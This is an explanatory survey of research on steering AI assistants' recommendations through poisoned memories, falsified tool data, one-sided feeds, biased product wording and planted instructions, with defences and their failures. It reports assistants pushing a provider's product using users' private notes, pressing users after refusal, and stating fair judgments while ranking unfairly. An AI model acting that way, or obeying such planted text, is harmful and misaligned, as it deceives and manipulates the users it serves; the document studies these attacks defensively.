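Their test has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five biases and seven professional domains. The biases are impatience, frugality, a taste for simplicity, comfort with risk and a wish for autonomy. The domains are healthcare, finance, law, software infrastructure, education, e-commerce and marketing. For each scenario, the researchers compared biased memories with matched neutral ones. They calculated a degradation rate r = |D| / |P*|, where P* is the set of settings that matter for the task and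 D is the subset whose values were worse than they were without memory. They measured the effect of the bias as Δ, the rate with biased memories minus the rate with neutral ones.

The conference abstract of *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, on the ICML 2026 site, covers seven models and reports rises of up to 3.6 points on a five-point scale scored by a judge. The current full paper covers eight models and scores them with fixed rules. Biased memories produced degradation rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral ones, and the difference (Δ) ranged from 0.33 to 0.78. The effect persisted with three memory frameworks, including Mem0. The frameworks often dropped the personal context and kept only a general directive, so a supermarket habit could become a rule for everything.

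These are worst-case figures. The researchers had a language model rewrite each scenario over four rounds to maximize drift in GPT-5.2, and some memories shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers gave each scenario another scenario's memories, with no shared key terms, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. It is unknown how often such drift occurs with real users' memories.

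The test is evidence that memories from one domain can affect another, but not that an attacker can plant them, since no attacker planted these. It also measured settings in tool calls, not recommendations, though the same effect could change recommendations too. For example, if the assistant has stored that the user buys the cheapest groceries, it might sort a booking site by price for a trip that an employer is paying for, and leave quieter, more expensive hotels off its list.

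This result differs from the near-zero effect that Pulipaka and colleagues found on unrelated questions, probably because the memories had different content. A preference for one brand of drink has no bearing on a question about insurance, but impatience can affect almost any choice. Dabas and colleagues also selected their scenarios for strong effects. An attacker who plants a general trait can influence more kinds of choices, but can't use it to promote the Corvane by name. A false trait that happens to favour the Corvane, such as indifference to noise, might have broad influence and still steer users toward the product, but neither experiment tested this.

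### Controls on what the assistant remembers

A developer can act when the assistant saves an entry, when it retrieves one, or when an entry is about to affect an answer. The simplest step is to instruct the model not to save anything a document asks it to save. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 still saved 96.8% of the false memories when given plain warnings of this kind. Automatically refined warnings cut the rate to between 0% and 6.2% across the six models, and users could still save things by asking directly. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the refined warnings, Kimi K2.6's rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

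Filters that look for hostile instructions can miss a false preference, since it need not contain any. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that caught 83% of indirect prompt injections rejected none of 360 poisoned memories. A check built for memory entries did better in *MEMORY Wins All* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), detecting 82.1% of planted opinions and wrongly flagging 5.6% of harmless entries.

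The assistant could ask the user before it saves anything to memory. This should work well against false preferences, because people can judge a statement about their own tastes, and someone who has never heard of the Corvane will know that they don't favour it. A request to save a website as a trusted source is easier to approve without thinking, particularly when the user has just read a useful article there.

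Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the nearest test, which measured disclosure rather than consent. They added a line to the user's request asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the share of replies that kept the attack hidden fell from 82.1% to 7.1%. The assistant still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, down from 94.6%, so the user would have had to notice the report and delete the entry. Asking for a report also does little when the assistant checks the inbox on a schedule and may not message the user at all.

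Researchers have tested storing provenance with each memory entry as a defense, with mixed results. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), a gate that used provenance kept the success rate of injected entries at zero, whether there were two or fifteen, but it weakened when the attacker forged an entry's origin. The gate also marked down entries that read like instructions, so the result may not hold for entries that simply state a preference.

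How a system combines provenance with other signals also matters. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) finds that a confident tone can inflate a trust score based on content alone. It recommends giving each entry the lower of its content and provenance scores, so that good writing can't make up for a bad origin. *Utility Under Attack* examined adding a provenance term to the similarity score and found no usable setting for the term. With it, an untrusted entry ranked below even a moderately similar trusted one, which would also bury harmless facts learned from email.

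Even a correct source label has limits. *Is it my preference?* describes an attack in which the record names the right publisher but attributes the preference to the wrong party. With a "Summarize with AI" button, a simple label would name the user as the source. *CAPTURE* (2026) adds that when a user revises a preference through a summarised document, the resulting record looks the same as one left by an attack, so a strict rule would discard some real changes of mind.

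**Entries limited to one domain.** *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends rules for what an assistant may store and a barrier that stops it from treating outside content as equal to the user's own words. The effect of limiting an entry to one domain depends on whether the limit is based on the entry's subject or its source. A rule that keeps grocery habits out of travel planning would address the drift that Dabas and colleagues measured, but it would not stop the planted Corvane entry, which would pass as a travel preference. A rule based on source would keep anything learned from a health page out of hotel advice, but if applied to email, it would also block a genuine preference learned from an old booking confirmation.

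Dabas and colleagues tested a small model that removes memories irrelevant to the request, which is close to limiting memory by subject. It removed every biased memory in their own scenarios, where the personal and professional subjects were clearly separate. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. An instruction to ignore irrelevant memories worked less well. It lowered GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, compared with 0.07 when the memories were neutral.

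*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) comes close to giving memories an expiry date. It uses a trust score that falls as an entry ages, until the system stops using the entry. This limits how long a false memory can do harm, but it gives little protection in the first weeks, when a planted entry is as fresh as a real one. It also makes the assistant forget true preferences that probably still apply, such as a poor sleeper's preference for a quiet room.

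Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and clear the memory from time to time. It also warns in the same article that users who suspected manipulation would not know how to check for it or fix it. *What should AI forget?* (2026) had a small group of participants compare two designs for controlling memory and rate their usability, clarity and trustworthiness. Those ratings don't measure whether people can find a planted entry. Someone looking for the Corvane entry would have to pick out one false sentence from a list of true ones, all written by the assistant in the same style.

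## How false or slanted data steers advice without any instruction

Most of the text planted in the attacks on mailboxes and memory consisted of instructions about what to recommend or remember. An attacker can also alter the data the assistant reads and let it draw its own conclusion. If the Hotel Corvane's listing falsely claims that every room faces a quiet courtyard, an assistant looking for a quiet room could reason soundly from that claim, recommend the hotel, and leave the user with a room over a busy road.

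Developers want assistants to rely on retrieved facts. Training data doesn't include tonight's room prices, so an assistant takes them from the booking site, and a false price there can change its advice. Filters for hostile instructions miss both false prices and false preferences because neither contains an instruction.

False data in one domain can also change advice in another. Suppose a euro really costs 86 pence and the market data connector reports 90. A quiet rival hotel at €180 a night costs £154.80, but the assistant calculates £162 and drops it for exceeding the user's £160 limit. The Corvane, at €170, stays on the list at £153. The attacker would have to corrupt the data feed, which is much harder than sending an email. The main experiments on false data keep the data and the advice in the same domain.

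### Investment advice from falsified data

In *Sell Me This Stock*, Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) replayed 23-turn conversations about investing with eight language models, running each conversation once with clean tool data and once with manipulated data. An earlier version, *AgentDrift* (2026), covers seven of these paired comparisons by model and describes the method in detail.

*AgentDrift* used conversations from ten users in a public collection of financial advice dialogues. In each turn, the assistant fetched figures for ten real stocks, could look up news, and returned a ranked list of three to five stocks. The researchers gave each stock a risk score, from 1 for Procter & Gamble to 5 for Tesla. Recommended stocks should score no higher than 2 for a cautious user or 3 for a moderate one.

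For the manipulated runs, the researchers made four changes at once:

- They replaced each risk score r with 6 − r, so Tesla scored 1 and Procter & Gamble 5.
- They adjusted volatility, past losses and expected returns to agree with the false scores.
- They added three headlines that presented risky stocks as safe and safe stocks as risky.
- They added a fund that triples the daily movements of the Nasdaq index and gave it a risk score of 1.

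The market data tool also sorts stocks by how closely their scores match the user's tolerance. For a cautious user, the falsified list therefore starts with Amazon, Simon Property and 3M, which all have a true score of 4. A model that took the first three would recommend three unsuitable stocks.

Across the eight models, the recommendations did not match the user's risk profile in 65% to 99% of turns. When the assistants cited a risk score, 80% of the citations repeated the manipulated value exactly. They also described high-risk stocks in reassuring language, at rates from 14% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B to 69% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

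The attack did not cause all of those mismatches. In the seven-model version, clean sessions already had unsuitable recommendations in 46% to 78% of turns. A turn counted as unsuitable if it included even one unsuitable stock, and only four of the ten stocks suited a cautious user, so any list of five failed for that user. A measure that also records how far the riskiest stock exceeded the user's limit rose by 0.13 to 0.48 risk points per turn under attack, so the effect is real but smaller than it appears from the headline percentages.

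Bad data can affect a recommendation directly, or it can change the assistant's memory of the user and so affect later recommendations. Wu and colleagues separated the two routes. *Sell Me This Stock* reports that contaminating only the current turn still produced 95% of the violations. That figure may instead be a share of turns, because in *AgentDrift*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended unsuitable stocks in 94.8% of turns when only the current data was false, and in 92.6% under the full attack. On either reading, the attacker doesn't need the assistant to remember anything, and clearing its memory wouldn't have helped. In 69 of the 70 pairings of user and model, the first violation came in the first turn.

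The researchers call their full manipulation a stress test, because anyone who compared the scores with a reference list would notice it. So they tried subtler versions on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they changed each risk score by no more than one point, the assistant still recommended unsuitable stocks in 93.9% of turns, and their monitors did not detect the change.

The evidence that false headlines alone steer advice is weaker. The researchers scored the difference between two lists from 0 (identical) to 1. False headlines without false numbers produced a difference of 0.176, which the paper presents as significant. But when the researchers repeated clean sessions, the models they accessed through an online service produced lists that differed by 0.174 to 0.230. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of those models, so its response to the headlines may be ordinary variation between runs.

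### How the usual quality score missed the harm

Researchers often grade ranked recommendations with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). Each item has a relevance grade, and an item counts for less the lower it stands on the list:

DCG = Σ rel(k) / log₂(k + 1)

NDCG = DCG / IDCG

Here rel(k) is the grade of the item in position k, and IDCG is the DCG of the best possible list, so a perfect list scores 1. In the stock experiment, the grades came from an expert ranking and were the same for every user. A risky stock with a high grade therefore received full credit even on a cautious user's list.

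Wu and colleagues also define a suitability-aware version, sNDCG. It gives a grade of zero to any stock above the user's risk limit and compares the result with the best list of suitable stocks.

An invented example with three stocks shows the difference. The user accepts a risk of up to 2 and asks for two recommendations.

| Stock | Relevance grade | True risk | Risk after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
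| Alder Water | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Birch Foods | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cobalt Robotics | 3 | 5 | 1 |

With clean data, the assistant recommends Alder and then Birch, for a DCG of 3 + 2/1.585 = 4.26. The best pair by grade alone is Alder and Cobalt, with a DCG of 4.89, so the NDCG is 4.26/4.89 = 0.87. With the false data, only Cobalt appears to meet the limit and Birch is the next closest, so the assistant recommends Cobalt and then Birch. The NDCG is again 0.87.

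The best suitable pair is Alder and Birch, so the clean list has an sNDCG of 1.00. On the manipulated list, Cobalt scores zero and Birch adds 1.26, which gives an sNDCG of 1.26/4.26 = 0.30. The example also shows that sNDCG can exceed NDCG, because the two scores divide by different ideal lists. This contradicts a remark in *AgentDrift* that it never can.

The seven models showed a similar pattern:

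| Model | NDCG, clean | NDCG, manipulated | sNDCG, clean | sNDCG, manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 | 0.700 | 0.384 | 0.305 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.632 | 0.278 | 0.272 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 | 0.707 | 0.383 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.443 | 0.333 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 0.467 | 0.290 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.298 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.508 | 0.335 |

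NDCG went up with the false data for four of the seven models. Adjusting the relevance grades to each user's risk profile didn't reveal the problem either; only the explicit penalty for unsuitable stocks did.

The paper reports that sNDCG kept 51% to 74% of its clean value, but this overstates the damage for at least one model. The calculation averages the ratios from each turn and excludes turns where the clean list scored zero, so it misses any improvement on those turns. Qwen2.5-7B kept 71% by this method, although its average sNDCG barely changed.

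A developer could also keep suitability out of the quality score and report it separately. *SafeCRS* (2026), which tests film and game recommendations, does this with a penalty that is larger the higher an unsafe item ranks.

### Why noticing the tampering didn't change the advice

Wu and colleagues asked the model to verify its own recommendation, but this failed because the check relied on the same manipulated data. For example, a model checking whether Tesla suits a cautious investor looks up Tesla's risk score, finds the manipulated value of 1 and approves the choice.

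When asked to compare the tool's data with what it had learned in training, a frontier model flagged the contamination in 99% to 100% of turns, but the overall suitability of its recommendations stayed the same. Without being asked to compare, Claude Sonnet noticed the problem in about 2% of turns, and it didn't change its recommendations either.

*Sell Me This Stock* attributes this to the assistant's decisions staying grounded in the tool's data even after a warning. The task format may have contributed, since the assistant in *AgentDrift* had to fetch data and return a ranked list every turn and could not decline. A flag neither removed the false scores from the context nor replaced them with true ones. The researchers also found that Gemma 3 12B's internal activity differed between deliberately inverted and randomly shuffled data, but intervening on that activity recovered less than 6%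 of the lost safety. They conclude that a safe system needs to check suitability against data the assistant can't influence.

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) found a similar gap between belief and choice. Models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but had little effect on the models' stated probability that the risky asset was good. A correct estimate in an assistant's answer is therefore weak evidence that the assistant based its recommendation on that estimate.

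A warning in the reply may help a careful user, but it shouldn't count as resistance if the recommendation stays the same. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) scores a recommendation of the planted product as an endorsement, even if the assistant adds a general caveat such as advice to try a demonstration first.

### One-sided selections of ordinary posts

An attacker who controls which items the assistant reads may not need to falsify any of them. In *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Usman, 2026), models scrolled through ten rounds of posts before making a decision, and only the choice and order of the posts varied. Over 2,785 decisions by four open models, one-sided feeds sometimes had a large effect, in the most extreme case raising the share of runs with a given choice from 5% to 100%. The effect extended to security decisions, such as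 removing an approval step before software goes live. A frontier model kept its original choice.

That first version, from May 2026, also claimed that a feed could sway an undecided model but not change a preference it already had. The revised study, *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (2 October 2026), no longer treats this as confirmed and limits its claims to one subject, remote work.

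In the revised study, each model played an undecided professional and read 45 synthetic posts, selected to favour either office work or remote work. It then answered six questions, each with three options ranging from office-centred to remote-centred. Usman compared the average answers after the two feeds, with a difference of 1 equal to a shift of one option. The same models also received one-sided material as a fixed file of documents, which is closer to what an assistant gets from a search.

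| Model | Average shift after the feed | Average shift after the file |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| LFM2.5 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Apertus | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Granite 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron 3 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.83 | 1.02 |

LFM2.5 barely responded to either format, while GLM-4.7 was little affected by the feed but shifted somewhat after reading the file. The effect also depended on the decision. The same pool of posts moved Granite 4 by a full option on company work policy and by 0.90 on team design, but by only 0.05 on exceptions to the policy. On the performance review question, Apertus moved 0.35 in the opposite direction from the posts. All six questions were about the workplace, so the results show transfer between related decisions but don't test transfer between domains.

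Usman separately tested three tiers of OpenAI's Codex agent, named Sol, Terra and Luna. None of the 18 combinations of tier and question showed a statistically significant shift after 45 posts, once he corrected for the number of tests. The largest shift was 0.40. Five posts had a larger effect on Luna (0.65 to 0.75) than 45 did (0.05 to 0.40). Usman cautions that this doesn't prove the agents are robust, and the design can't separate the model's effect from that of the software around it.

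In a control experiment on a susceptible model, the selection of posts caused the shift, while reordering the same posts did not. If this holds for web search, someone trying to steer an assistant would have to change which pages it reads, because moving a page up the list would have little effect. However, the posts were short synthetic arguments without real sources, and an assistant comparing hotels can also use prices and locations.

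He also tried warning the models that an untrusted system had selected the documents and might favour one side. On average, this reduced the shift by only 0.025, which could be chance. OLMo 3 improved by 0.175, but others stayed about the same or got slightly worse.

### Wording that favours the worse option

Advertisers usually control only the text about their own product. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, BiasRecBench, to test how such text affects an assistant's choice. The model receives a user's request and a set of options, one of which is designed to be the best. The researchers add biased wording to a worse option and check whether the model switches to it.

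The best option has to be better than the others, but only slightly, because the model will choose a far better option however the others are described. If the options were equal, a switch would not show that the model had made a worse choice. In the shopping tasks, the best product meets every requirement in the request and the others each miss one. In recruitment, the best candidate has the right education, experience and skills, and the others have two of the three. The third task is choosing between academic papers, using reviewers' scores to measure quality.

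The benchmark compares each model's accuracy before and after the change and records how often it picks the option with the biased wording. The wording ranges from sales pressure and claims of popularity to invented endorsements and direct commands. Tang and colleagues report that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 often chose the options with such wording, even though they could identify the best option without it. Newer models may do better. The planted wording and the choice were always in the same domain. The gap between the options was narrow, so the results apply to close decisions, which are common when several hotels meet a user's needs.

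The benchmark assumes that the added text leaves the option's quality unchanged. That is reasonable for a deliberately irrelevant addition, such as an author's promise to save polar bears. It's less convincing for a 90%-off flash sale, because a buyer has good reason to prefer a much cheaper product if the offer is real. In that case, the model's mistake is treating the discount as real.

### Where marketing ends and manipulation begins

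One way to separate marketing from manipulation is to ask whether the content would leave a reader with a false belief that matters to the choice. By this test, the Corvane's invented courtyard is manipulation, and so is a false claim that only one room is left. Calling the hotel charming is not, because it makes no factual claim that could mislead anyone about the noise.

An advertisement can mislead an assistant even when its claim is literally true. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) describes an attack built around "blizyester", an invented word that the attacker links to harm in pages planted on the web. When a product is advertised as free of blizyester, an assistant with a search tool looks up the word, finds the warnings and recommends the product as safer than its rivals. The claim is true of every product, but it influences the assistant only because the assistant believes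 that the danger exists.

A test based on authority follows from Wang and colleagues' argument about publishing rights. Content fails the test if it tries to make the assistant's decision for it. An order to rank the Corvane first fails, even if it appears beside an accurate description of the hotel. Text that poses as a message from the user or the developer also fails.

| Content about the Corvane | Deceives? | Claims authority over the assistant? |
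|---|---|---|
| Praise for its charm | No | No |
| A false claim that every room is quiet | Yes | No |
| Accurate facts with an order to rank it first | No | Yes |
| A forged note from the user asking for the Corvane | Yes | Yes |

Either test alone would miss cases that have already occurred. *Understanding and Exploiting Initialization Anchoring Weakness in Feedback-Based Agent Planning* (2026) cites a New York Times report on job applicants who put instructions for AI screening tools in their résumés. Every qualification on such a résumé could be true, so only the authority test reliably catches it. The paper also cites a report by China's 3.15 Gala, an annual consumer-rights broadcast, that companies used fabricated promotional articles to get AI systems to recommend their products. Only the deception test reliably catches those articles, because they needn't contain any instructions.

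The authority test is easier to apply, because an order is usually visible in the text. To apply the deception test, someone has to know whether the Corvane's rooms are quiet. One-sided selection is even harder to judge, because every post in a feed may be honest, and any deception lies in presenting the selection as representative. Usman points out that the purpose of retrieval is to update on evidence, so a changed recommendation doesn't by itself prove that anyone attacked the assistant.

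Content can be true and contain no instructions, yet still lead to bad advice. For example, a hotel called the Corvane might truthfully advertise that it has one room left. If an assistant then recommends it over a quieter hotel, the assistant has given too much weight to scarcity and is at fault, not the hotel.

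## What happens at the recommendation and in the user's decision

When an assistant writes hotel advice, the planted text is one item among many in its context. The attacker profits only if the assistant favours the Hotel Corvane and the user then chooses it. Most experiments measure only whether the assistant favours the hotel.

### Moving a product up the list

Early tests found that planted instructions could raise a product's rank considerably. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) published web pages for invented cameras and asked Bing's assistant to choose between these cameras and real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Planted instructions raised the recommendation rate for the invented cameras from 34.0% to 59.4%, just above the 57.9% for the real ones. For *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational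 Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) took the lowest-ranked of eight products in each of 50 categories and used a language model to find text that would promote it. With GPT-4 Turbo, the text closed 83% of the gap to first place on average. The same text closed 54% of the gap when a search model from Perplexity read it on live web pages.

The instruction can also sit on a page unrelated to the product's owner. Nestaas and colleagues used one such page to make Bing cite a single news site and ignore its competitors. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on the promoted page. But in 80% of the successful attacks, the answer didn't mention the page that carried the instruction, so a user who checked the citations wouldn't have found it.

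Sellers have an incentive to copy each other. In the same tests, each seller gained by planting instructions whatever the others did, but all of them got fewer recommendations when many did it. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) finds a similar problem with claims of expert endorsement, which contain no instructions. A brand that used these claims gained 0.802 on the paper's payoff measure, but only 0.007 when every brand used them, and brands that abstained received no recommendations.

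In all these tests, the planted text and the recommendation belonged to the same domain. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) has a design that could test whether text planted in one domain affects recommendations in another. (GEO, or generative engine optimization, means writing web content so that AI answers feature it.) The method inserts a single brand mention into an article, using either a brand from the article's own domain or a plausibly connected one from outside it. An article about sleep could mention the Corvane this way without giving the assistant any instructions.

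### When the instruction backfires

Some newer models do the opposite of what the planted text asks. Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, gave seven models 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds and asked them to rank the products. The target was the Edifier NeoBuds Pro 3, a capable product from a little-known brand. Without the documents, neither of the two models Paeng checked ever recommended it. Four of the documents were about Edifier, and Paeng altered one of them. Across more than 4,500 trials, Paeng counted how often the target finished in the top two.

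| Model | Original documents | Persuasive wording only | Planted instruction only | Both, in a document three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The persuasive wording consisted of emotional stories, hints that the product was new, and unfounded claims that it ranked first. It raised the target's rate in all four models, though the increases for GPT-4o-mini and Opus could be due to chance. The planted instruction helped the target in GPT-4o-mini and hurt it badly in Sonnet and Opus. Three newer GPT models also promoted the target when Paeng combined the instruction with a longer document. In GPT-5.4, for example, the rate rose from 24% to 82%.

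Claude returned an ordinary ranking with other brands at the top and never refused to answer, so a user would have had no sign that anything had happened to Edifier.

To find out whether Opus had merely ignored the altered document, Paeng replaced it with a review of an unrelated brand. The target then reached the top two in 28% of trials, compared with 0% in the last column of the table, even though the same three clean Edifier documents were present both times. Paeng infers that Opus penalized the whole brand. The last column combines several changes, but with the instruction alone the rate for Opus was 8%, still below 28%. The case is weaker for Sonnet, whose rate was 8% both with the instruction alone and with the document replaced, as it would be if Sonnet had ignored only that document.

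The result varied by brand. The combined changes lowered Opus's rate for Apple's earbuds from 76% to 42%. Its rate for Samsung's fell from 34% to 20%, which could be chance. Haiku promoted all three brands. An instruction planted in an Apple document had no significant effect on Edifier, so Opus was not giving less weight to the documents in general.

Opus could recognise the planted text and still treat the product unfairly. When Paeng made it check every document for planted instructions before ranking, it found the instruction in every trial. In 96% of trials it also said it would judge the products on their merits, but it put the target product in the top two in only 4%, compared with 72% when the documents were clean and it reasoned step by step. In the investment experiments by Wu and colleagues, models made a different mistake, continuing to rely on data they had noticed was false.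 In both studies, the models' stated judgments were a poor guide to their recommendations.

Telling the models which criteria to use, such as battery life and price, helped more than warning them about manipulation. It raised Opus's rate to 36% and Sonnet's to 22%, still below their rates with clean documents. Showing them an example pair of clean and altered documents left the rates at 0% and 2%.

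Paeng attributes the suppression to safety training, which teaches a model to reject manipulative input. The experiment can't isolate that cause because it compares finished models from two companies, and those models differ in many other ways. Haiku had the same general kind of training as Opus but showed no suppression from the instruction alone.

### Planting text to sink a competitor

If an assistant penalises the brand that a planted instruction promotes, someone could harm a competitor by planting an instruction that promotes it. Suppose someone working for the Corvane posts a guest review of a quieter hotel that includes an obvious order to recommend that hotel. An assistant that reacted like Opus 4.6 would drop the quieter hotel, and anyone who found the review would suspect that hotel of cheating. A defence that assumes the beneficiary of an instruction wrote it makes the same error.

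Paeng describes the reverse attack as a technical possibility. The attacker would have to know which model the assistant uses, since the GPT models in the study would have promoted the competitor. The altered document would also have to reach the assistant, whereas Paeng put all 40 documents directly into the context, with no search step or sequence of tool calls. The evidence comes from one author and one language, and both the planted text and the recommendations concerned only earbuds. Anthropic has since released newer Claude models.

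### A provider that never sees the user's notes

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang et al., October 2026) follows the attack through to the user's choice and divides the planted text into three parts. Target control keeps the provider's product at the centre of the assistant's advice. Private binding tells the assistant to connect the product to what it knows about the user. Prospective support has the assistant offer help with the next step, such as a setup checklist.

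The assistant writes the personal argument itself, using the user's notes or memory. Only this use of private details crosses between domains here, because the provider's text was about its own product. The details never reach the provider, so a safeguard that checks for leaked data would find nothing.

The 144 test cases covered 24 decisions, each with two user profiles and three levels of quality for the target. The assistant compared three products and could make one proposal, which the simulated user then accepted or rejected. The researchers ran the cases in three existing test environments for proactive assistants, which offer help without waiting to be asked each time. GPT-5 was the assistant, and the table averages the results over six simulated user models.

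| Environment | How the assistant learns about the user | Assistant recommended the target, neutral → attack | User chose the target, neutral → attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE | It can open the user's notes | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% |
| TGL | A separate step decides whether to intervene and which recent activity to pass on | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | The software retrieves memories of the user | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% |

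The large rise in PARE is partly due to a low baseline. With neutral text, GPT-5 almost never connected the target with the user's notes. When GPT-5 also played the user, it accepted one of the three products in only 36% of cases. The attack raised this to 90%, and nearly all of those acceptances were for the target. The planted text sent the assistant to the notes, which led it to write the kind of proposal a good assistant would write anyway, but for a product the provider had picked in advance.

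Most of the other assistants Wang and colleagues tested used the notes more readily without being prompted. Across five of them, with GPT-5 as the user, the attack increased how often the target was chosen by an average of 27.9 percentage points in PARE (to 61.7%), 32.9 in TGL (to 55.0%) and 26.7 in ProPerSim (to 53.8%). These smaller gains probably better indicate what the attack adds when the assistant is already competent at personal advice.

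The researchers also gave the planted text false authority, wording their representative example as an assignment from the platform. The results therefore apply to forged instructions and provide little evidence about ordinary marketing copy. The researchers did not test any defences or try to evade them.

### What made the simulated users agree

The researchers then removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. This table shows how often the simulated user chose the target when GPT-5 played both roles.

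| Planted text | PARE | TGL | ProPerSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.8% | 23.6% | 27.1% |
| Target control | 43.8% | 34.7% | 45.8% |
| Target control and private binding | 79.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% |
| Target control and prospective support | 34.0% | 25.7% | 45.1% |
| All three | 88.2% | 56.9% | 55.6% |

Private binding had the largest effect. It added more in PARE than in ProPerSim, where the software already gave the assistant the user's memories. Offers of help alone had no effect for this pair of models. In PARE, target control with prospective support led the assistant to recommend the target in 97.9% of cases, but the user accepted it in only 34.0%, so measuring only recommendations would greatly overstate the success of this version of the attack.

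How much each part contributes depends on the assistant. With Gemini 3 Pro in PARE, adding offers of help to target control raised the rate at which the user chose the target from 58.3% to 75.0%, while adding private binding raised it only to 62.5%. Combining all three parts gave the highest rate in every environment.

Personal proposals might succeed simply because they contain more detail. To check this, Wang and colleagues took proposals from 43 PARE cases and showed different versions to the simulated user:

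- The original proposals, which used target control without private binding, averaged 446 words and won acceptance in 55.8% of cases.
- Expanding them to 970 words raised acceptance only to 60.5%, and cutting them to 239 words lowered it to 18.6%.
- Proposals that correctly matched the product to the user's requirements averaged 338 words and reached 90.7%.
- Proposals with a fixed or mismatched configuration won no acceptances, even at 567 words.

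A correct match therefore mattered more than length. The simulated user may have rejected every mismatched proposal partly because it is a model with the list of requirements in its context and can compare every item. A busy person might miss a wrong detail, so real users would probably accept some of these proposals.

The attack was less effective for inferior products, but it still worked. In one task, the inferior target was a grocery membership that cost $105.60 a year, while its rivals cost $92.16 and $96.00 and included saved shopping lists, which the target lacked. With neutral text and GPT-5 as the assistant, no simulated users chose an inferior target. With the full attack, they did so in 50.0% to 89.6% of cases in PARE, 12.5% to 58.3% in TGL and 16.7% to 29.2% in ProPerSim.

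One pair of runs involved software that handles incoming requests to a web service. With neutral text, the assistant listed the target's weaknesses and recommended another product. Under attack, the assistant recommended the target because the product suited the user's small existing settings file and would not require changes by the user's clients. Both reasons were true, but the target was the most expensive of the three products and had weaker monitoring. Every target met the user's basic requirements, so the experiments don't show whether the attack could lead someone to buy a product they couldn't use.

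### After the user says no

The main test ended after one proposal. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, the simulated user and the assistant could each send up to five messages. The providers wanted larger commitments, such as attending an event, taking on unpaid work or letting a company publish a testimonial. The user's profile contained good reasons to refuse.

With GPT-5 in both roles, full approval of the provider's request rose from 8% to 24%, or from two tasks to six. Among the other four pairings of models, approval rose from 8% to 20% in one and from 0% to 4% in another, stayed at 0% in a third, and fell from 4% to 0% in the last. Each rate is based on only 25 tasks, so a single task changes it by four percentage points.

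The effect on the assistant was clearer. In the GPT-5 pairing, its first reply recommended the provider's full request in 92% of conversations with the planted text, compared with 8% without it. In all five pairings, the planted text also made the assistant more likely to keep supporting the request immediately after the user resisted, by 8 to 40 percentage points.

The testimonial task shows how this happened. A company wanted to publish a sentence from the user's private message to its support staff. The user refused, saying the message was not a testimonial. The assistant, Gemini 3 Pro, answered that the company could leave out the name of the user's organisation and asked the user to reconsider. The assistant built this new argument from the user's situation; the provider had written its text before the conversation began and never saw the user's reply. The user refused again, and the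 assistant accepted this.

### What real people accept

The users in these tests were language models. The best evidence about people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular ebook readers were asked to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used a search page, and others talked to one of five assistants, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The software picked a random fifth of the books it displayed and marked them as sponsored.

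| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

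The last column gives the average share of a participant's guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. Those people account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive assistant reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

Arguing for sponsored books had a large effect on users' choices, but placing them first had little. This fits the PARE result in which the assistant nearly always recommended the target but users usually declined it. An attacker may gain much less by only getting the Corvane to the top of a list than by getting the assistant to argue for it.

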